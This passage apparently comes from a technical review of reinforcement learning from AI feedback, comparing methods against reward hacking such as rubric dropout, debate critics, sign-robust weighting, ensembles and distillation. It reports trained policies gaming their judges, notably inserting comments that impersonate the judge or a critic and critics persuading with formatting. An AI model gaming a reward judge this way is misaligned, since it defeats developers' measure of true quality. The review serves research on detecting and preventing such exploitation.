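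They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models on two benchmarks with different rubrics, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8B models.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
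| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the medical policy peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same benchmark rose to 72%. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Dropout hardly changed the peaks but made the later declines smaller. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters.

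Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can remain when another is dropped. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each independently half the time removes all three on only 12.5% of steps, while dropping them together half the time removes them on 50%. Dropping duplicates together raised the late reference scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The medical gains are small enough to be chance. Yang and colleagues repeated the ordinary dropout run only for the 4B medical model, where the two late-training scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science gains for the 8B model are larger, and Xia and colleagues found late-training gains of 1.3 to 4.2 points from dropout on four benchmarks.

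Dropout addresses the overuse of criteria already in the rubric, but it can't add missing ones. Yang and colleagues did not test whether evaluators without a rubric would prefer the resulting answers.

### Adding a known bias to the reward

In ordinary training, several flaws in the reward act at once, and true quality is hard to observe. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by adding a known flaw to the reward. One judge scored answers against the rubric. A second judge checked for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward if the feature was present. The score without this bonus served as the measure of quality.

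They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with four possible features for each. In two of the eight settings, the policy never exploited the bonus. The table shows the other six. The onset is the step by which the bonus had clearly made the two scores diverge and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps and is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. The benchmarks are IFBench for instruction following and HealthBench for health.

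| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset | Starting model | RL without the bonus | RL with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Health, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 43.2 |
| Health, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
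| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

In four of the six settings, the final policy scored lower than its starting model. In the other two it scored higher, but lost most of the improvement that the unbiased reward produced. Because the bonus was the only difference between the runs, this is stronger evidence of causation than the comparisons with natural rubrics, although it comes from one small model.

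Features that tended to appear in good answers spread sooner, presumably because training on the rubric already favoured them. Self-praise was more common in bad answers and took much longer to spread, showing no sign of doing so in the first 400 steps. It then did the most damage on both tasks.

A feature also spread faster after its onset if the model could produce it easily. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the other three features, and the format spread much more slowly during training.

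Wang and colleagues then gave the training logs to a language-model agent without telling it about the bonus. The best version of the agent detected the exploitation in all six runs and estimated its onset to within 16 steps in five of them. In the sixth, the format run, where the change was gradual, its estimate was 82 steps late.

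## Methods that narrow or reverse the shortfall

Detecting exploitation helps a developer decide when to stop training, but it doesn't improve the policy. Other methods change the training itself. Some limit the damage from the judge's errors, while others bring a teacher's answers or probabilities into reinforcement learning. Only about half of the experiments include an SFT baseline, so a method that improves on ordinary RLAIF may still do worse than SFT.

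### A critic that argues against each solution

Kenton and colleagues trained a policy in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary RLAIF, the judge received only the problem and the policy's solution. In debate, it also received a critique arguing that the solution was wrong. The same policy wrote the solution and the critique, under different instructions, and learned from both roles. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solution received a reward of 0.75 and the critique 0.25. After training, they kept only the policy's first solution, so the critic adds no computation when people use the model.

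| Reward during training | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Training with debate closed 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. All three runs peaked well above the starting checkpoint, whose accuracy was slightly below the judge's 66.7%. Debate and the judge alone differed more after the peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with debate accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues describe the losses after the peak as significant, but they tabulate only peak accuracies, so it is unclear whether the judge-only run ended below its SFT start.

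The two-point difference between the peaks comes from three ordinary runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

In the ordinary runs, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The debate policies did not learn to impersonate the judge or a critic, but they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

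Debate worked only when the critiques had a length limit. In early runs without one, the critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess, and found similar results with all three. The critic could still reason at any length in private. A short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error, so the judge could miss some valid objections.

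Even with the limit, the critic often relied on bold text, capital letters and complaints about ambiguous wording. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Debate improved the solutions, but it didn't produce especially honest critiques.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A single critique then protected accuracy less well, but letting the policy write a rebuttal brought accuracy close to that of debate with the normal judge. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

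Several simpler remedies failed. When the judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy exploited it faster. Asking for solutions in short numbered steps lowered the peak and steepened the decline. Critics that did not train alongside the policy did no better than the judge alone.

Exploitation may be hard to prevent partly because it transfers easily to new problems. Rewards on new problems stayed closer to rewards on training problems when the AI judge assigned them than when they were based on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the same trick can fool the judge on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few exploitable prompts could do widespread damage.

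The experiment compares debate with ordinary RLAIF, not with SFT on a stronger teacher's answers. It also uses problems with known answers, which makes the decline measurable. A judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a persuasive one when the question has no definite answer.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach keeps the same judge but changes how much the policy learns from each score. Because GRPO compares each reward with the group average, a scoring error is especially harmful when it puts an answer on the wrong side of that average. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) reduce the influence of answers that could easily end up on the wrong side.

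Their method uses the structure of a typical reward model. The model turns each answer into a vector of features $h$, and its last layer computes the reward as $w \cdot h + b$. In the variant of GRPO they use, an answer's advantage is simply its reward minus the group average, or $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average feature vector. If $w$ changes by a vector of length $\epsilon$, the advantage changes by at most $\epsilon \lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert$. The smallest change that can reverse its sign is therefore

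$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features are at distances of 1 and 5 from the group average, which gives $\Delta_j$ values of 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first answer gets a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of −1, so training makes the second answer less likely. In practice, $\epsilon$ varies from batch to batch so that a chosen share of answers gets a negative weight.

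Despite the paper's title, the preference labels came from models. A large reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano labelled pairs of answers, and a smaller reward model learned from the labels and trained the policy. The table gives the policy's win rates against human-written reference answers, as judged by the labelling model. "Ordinary RL" is the same GRPO variant without the new weights.

| Task and policy | SFT | Ordinary RL | Three reward models | Sign-based weights |
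|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On AlpacaFarm, both policies scored below their SFT starting checkpoints after ordinary RL, but above them with the new weights. The gain over SFT is clear for the 1.5B policy. For the 3B policy it is 2.9 points, less than the standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs. On summaries, ordinary RL already beat SFT, and the new weights helped most with Pythia 1B.

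The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning. Ono and colleagues chose the settings for each RL method by the evaluator's win rate, which a developer may not be able to measure. The SFT baseline imitated the datasets' reference answers rather than answers from the model that supplied the labels. The method still needed a KL penalty, because with a very small one the policy's true reward collapsed with or without the new weights. The benefit was largest when the reward model had learned from few comparisons.

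### Using several reward models

An ensemble accounts for uncertainty by scoring each answer with several reward models and penalising disagreement. Suppose three models score one answer 5, 5 and 5, and another 8, 5 and 2. The averages are equal, but using the lowest score instead would rank the first answer higher. This is more cautious because the 8 might be an error that the policy could exploit.

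This protection disappears when the models make the same mistake. If all three add two points for padding, they agree on the padded answer, and even the lowest score includes those two points. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members can share errors. Ensembles helped more when their members came from separate pre-training runs, which presumably made their errors less similar.

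In Ono and colleagues' experiments, the ensemble did better than ordinary RL on both AlpacaFarm policies but only about matched SFT. It did worse than ordinary RL on all four summarisation policies, and on Pythia 1B it also did worse than SFT. Each of the ensemble's three reward models was smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, but using larger ones did not help the Pythia 1B policy.

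### Rubrics that separate good answers from better ones

Zhang and colleagues fill gaps in an incomplete rubric by comparing strong answers. GPT-4.1 takes the two answers that score highest under the current rubric, identifies what distinguishes them and revises the rubric accordingly. For example, if two answers about the Moon both earned full marks, but one wrongly claimed that the Moon doesn't rotate, GPT-4.1 could add a criterion that penalises the claim. More cautious scoring can't supply missing criteria, and Rubric Dropout only varies the use of existing ones.

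Training with the first rubrics did not reliably beat SFT on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither did training with rubrics refined using answers from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On all four sets of prompts, rubrics refined using answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro or a mix of strong models led to higher win rates than SFT. The table shows how often each trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base won against Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1.

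| Training | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers | 35.9% | 29.6% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| RL, first rubrics | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| RL, refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| RL, refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| RL, refined with four varied pairs from strong models | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

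The fourth row is the fairest comparison with SFT, because both methods had two answers per prompt from the same teacher. Refinement led by less than a point on the general and health prompts, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,000 test prompts each. It led by 3.5 points on the LMArena prompts, which come from users of Chatbot Arena, and by 16 on finance. So a teacher's answers can be at least as useful for writing rubrics as for imitation, and sometimes much more useful.

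The last row shows larger gains, but its rubrics drew on 16 answers per prompt from a wider set of models, which the SFT baseline did not have. These policies also beat SFT on benchmarks with expert-written criteria, scoring 0.351 against 0.300 in health and 0.302 against 0.222 in finance. Both kinds of evaluation may favour the rubric-trained policies, since GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, and the benchmarks, like the rubrics, reward answers for meeting listed criteria. However, Zhang and colleagues report that stronger and more varied answers reduced overoptimisation in longer runs.

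### On-policy distillation

Ordinary RLAIF can reinforce a good answer only after the policy writes it, while SFT teaches good answers but only in the teacher's words. On-policy distillation combines sampling with imitation. The student, which is the model in training, writes an answer, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position in that answer. A common loss is

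$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Suppose the student begins its answer about the Moon with "As the Moon orbits, the Earth's" and gives "shadow" a 60% probability of coming next, while the teacher gives it 5%. Training lowers the probability of "shadow" at this point. A single score for the whole answer would not show where the mistake is, and a good teacher's answers, used for SFT, would probably never include this half-sentence.

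The extra detail can make training much faster. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report from the company Thinking Machines in which on-policy distillation matched an RL-trained policy in 7 to 10 times fewer steps and with 50 to 100 times less computation.

On-policy distillation does not fully solve the coverage problem. With the loss above, the update to each token is proportional to the student's probability of choosing it. Suppose the student gives one token 0.1% and another 99.9%, while the teacher gives each 50%. The push towards the rare token is about 70 times weaker than in SFT on the teacher's choices at that position. The method is therefore better at correcting what the student tends to write than at introducing something it almost never writes.

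### Combining a teacher with correct-answer rewards

On-policy distillation trains a student to copy its teacher's preferences whether or not the student's answer is good. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, found that students trained this way improved quickly but soon levelled off or declined, especially when the teacher came from a different model family. Their alternative, Distilled RL, uses the teacher only to adjust an ordinary GRPO update.

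In Distilled RL, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so there is no AI judge. If an answer's reward is above the group average, each token's update gets a weight based on the teacher's probability for that token divided by the student's. The method restricts this ratio to between 1/3 and 3, then divides it by the geometric mean of the ratios in the answer. Ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 become weights of 1.59, 0.79 and 0.79. The weights shift credit towards tokens with a higher teacher-to-student ratio without weakening the overall update. Other answers get the ordinary GRPO update, because the same weights would penalise those tokens most heavily.

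The table gives average accuracy on ten mathematics benchmarks. The teacher, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO, scored 59.0%.

| Student | Start | On-policy distillation | GRPO | Distilled RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3% | 56.0% | 57.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7% | 35.3% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

Distilled RL worked best for all three students, and the largest matched its teacher. Also applying the teacher's weights to below-average answers lowered the 4B student's average by 8.8 points. The teacher's style of reasoning also mattered. A second teacher was just as accurate but wrote shorter solutions, and the 4B student learned less from it, reaching 56.9%.

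The experiment has no SFT baseline, and its results may not carry over to AI feedback. A developer could replace the correctness check with a judge's score, but the teacher's weights only redistribute credit within an answer, so training would still reinforce any wrong answer the judge accepted.

### A model as its own teacher

Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation needs neither a stronger teacher nor a judge during training. The teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model that is given the rubric, and the student answers without it. This works because models write much better answers, at least by the rubric's standards, when given the criteria. Adding the rubric to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on medical questions from 33% to 78%. The student is trained to close this gap, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues used a similar gap as a stopping signal.

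Rezaei and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge for GRPO and GPT-5.4 as the evaluator for both. They trained four Qwen models on medical and science questions and tested each on two benchmarks per subject. Self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, effectively the same as GRPO's 5.9 and 4.5. On the benchmarks closest to the training data, self-distillation captured only part of the improvement that came from seeing the rubric, about 20% in medicine and 11% in science.

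The answers differed more than the scores. When a language model checked answers from the 7B medical policies, the average number of factual claims per answer had risen from 15.8 to 38.4 with GRPO, and the share that were false from 30.5% to 45.1%. With self-distillation, they had risen to 25.8 claims and 35.1%. Self-distillation therefore reduced the damage from an incomplete rubric but didn't remove it.

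A better judge can restore GRPO's advantage. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GRPO matched self-distillation on medical questions and led by 39.2% to 35.9% on science. The comparison doesn't include SFT, so it can't show whether the student would have learned as much by imitating the answers its starting model writes when shown the rubric.

### Rewarding similarity to the SFT answers

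Stronger SFT data often remove the shortfall's apparent remedy, since feedback then adds less, but the same data can also supply a reward. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, have the policy write eight answers to each prompt and reward each for its similarity to the reference answer that SFT would imitate. An embedding model turns both answers into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

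$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y) \rVert\, \lVert E(y^*) \rVert}$$

Here $y$ is the policy's answer, $y^*$ the reference answer and $E$ the embedding model. Vectors that point in the same direction give a reward of 1, so the policy can earn a high reward for expressing the reference's meaning in different words. But no answer, even a better one, can score higher than a copy of the reference. Two answers on the same topic may also have similar vectors even when one contains a serious factual error.

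The researchers trained three pre-trained models on 100,000 examples from each of two instruction datasets, Tülu and Infinity. They tried a small embedding model with 33 million parameters and a large one with 8 billion. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates.

| Model and data | SFT | RLSR, small embedding model | RLSR, large embedding model | SFT, then RLSR with the large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
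| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu | 4.1% | 8.6% | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tülu | 8.3% | 16.4% | 14.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Tülu | 14.1% | 19.1% | 20.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Infinity | 14.9% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Infinity | 21.0% | 26.3% | 30.4% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Infinity | 37.1% | 35.9% | 42.2% | 46.5% |

With the large embedding model, RLSR beat SFT in five of the six settings. Both methods used the same prompts and answers, so the comparison is direct, and the reward does not depend on a judge's opinion of quality. SFT followed by RLSR did better than either alone. The length adjustment affects some of these results. Without it, the 32B model trained on Tülu data scored 10.9% after SFT and 10.4% after RLSR with the large embedding model.

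RLSR did not reliably teach precise instruction following. On IFEval, Llama scored 18.0% before training. SFT on the Tülu data raised this to 58.4%, while RLSR raised it to only 20.6% with the small embedding model and lowered it to 13.7% with the large one. Similarity of meaning probably depends little on whether an answer has the required number of words or the right format.

RLSR with the small embedding model also beat SFT on 9 to 16 of 18 standard benchmarks, depending on the model and data. Some of these wins reflect less forgetting rather than new ability. For example, SFT on the Tülu data lowered Llama's MMLU score from 65.4% to 57.0%, while RLSR left it at 65.0%. The researchers also tuned the two methods unevenly, adjusting the RLSR learning rate to each model family but using a single rate for all SFT runs.

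### What the methods cost

Judge calls are often a major expense. In Rezaei and colleagues' GRPO runs, the judge assessed 16 answers per prompt in each of five passes through the data, about a million answers for the medical questions alone. Self-distillation needed no judge calls and only one answer per prompt in each pass. Debate adds computation because the policy has to write critiques as well as solutions. Kenton and colleagues also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate stable, and only half of each batch trained the solutions, so accuracy took longer to peak.

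Some changes add little training time. Sign-based weights left the time per training step almost unchanged because they reuse features the reward model has already computed, but a developer who buys scores from a commercial judge will not have access to those features. An ensemble requires keeping several reward models in memory. Distilled RL runs the teacher in place of the usual reference model, and for Qwen3-4B its steps soon became faster than GRPO's because the student's answers became shorter.

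RLSR samples eight answers for every reference answer that SFT imitates, and a developer could instead spend the money for this sampling on more or better reference answers. Tuning adds to the expense, since debate needed a suitable word limit and the sign-based method needed a suitable share of negative weights. To choose these settings well, a developer needs a trusted measure of quality, which RLAIF often lacks.

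Several of the methods also need a good teacher model. On-policy distillation and Distilled RL need the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student chose, so they cannot use a service that returns only text. Refined rubrics and RLSR need only finished answers, but those answers could also be used for SFT. Debate, sign-based weights and self-distillation do not need a stronger model, although self-distillation can only teach a model to do without the rubric what it can already do with the rubric in its prompt.
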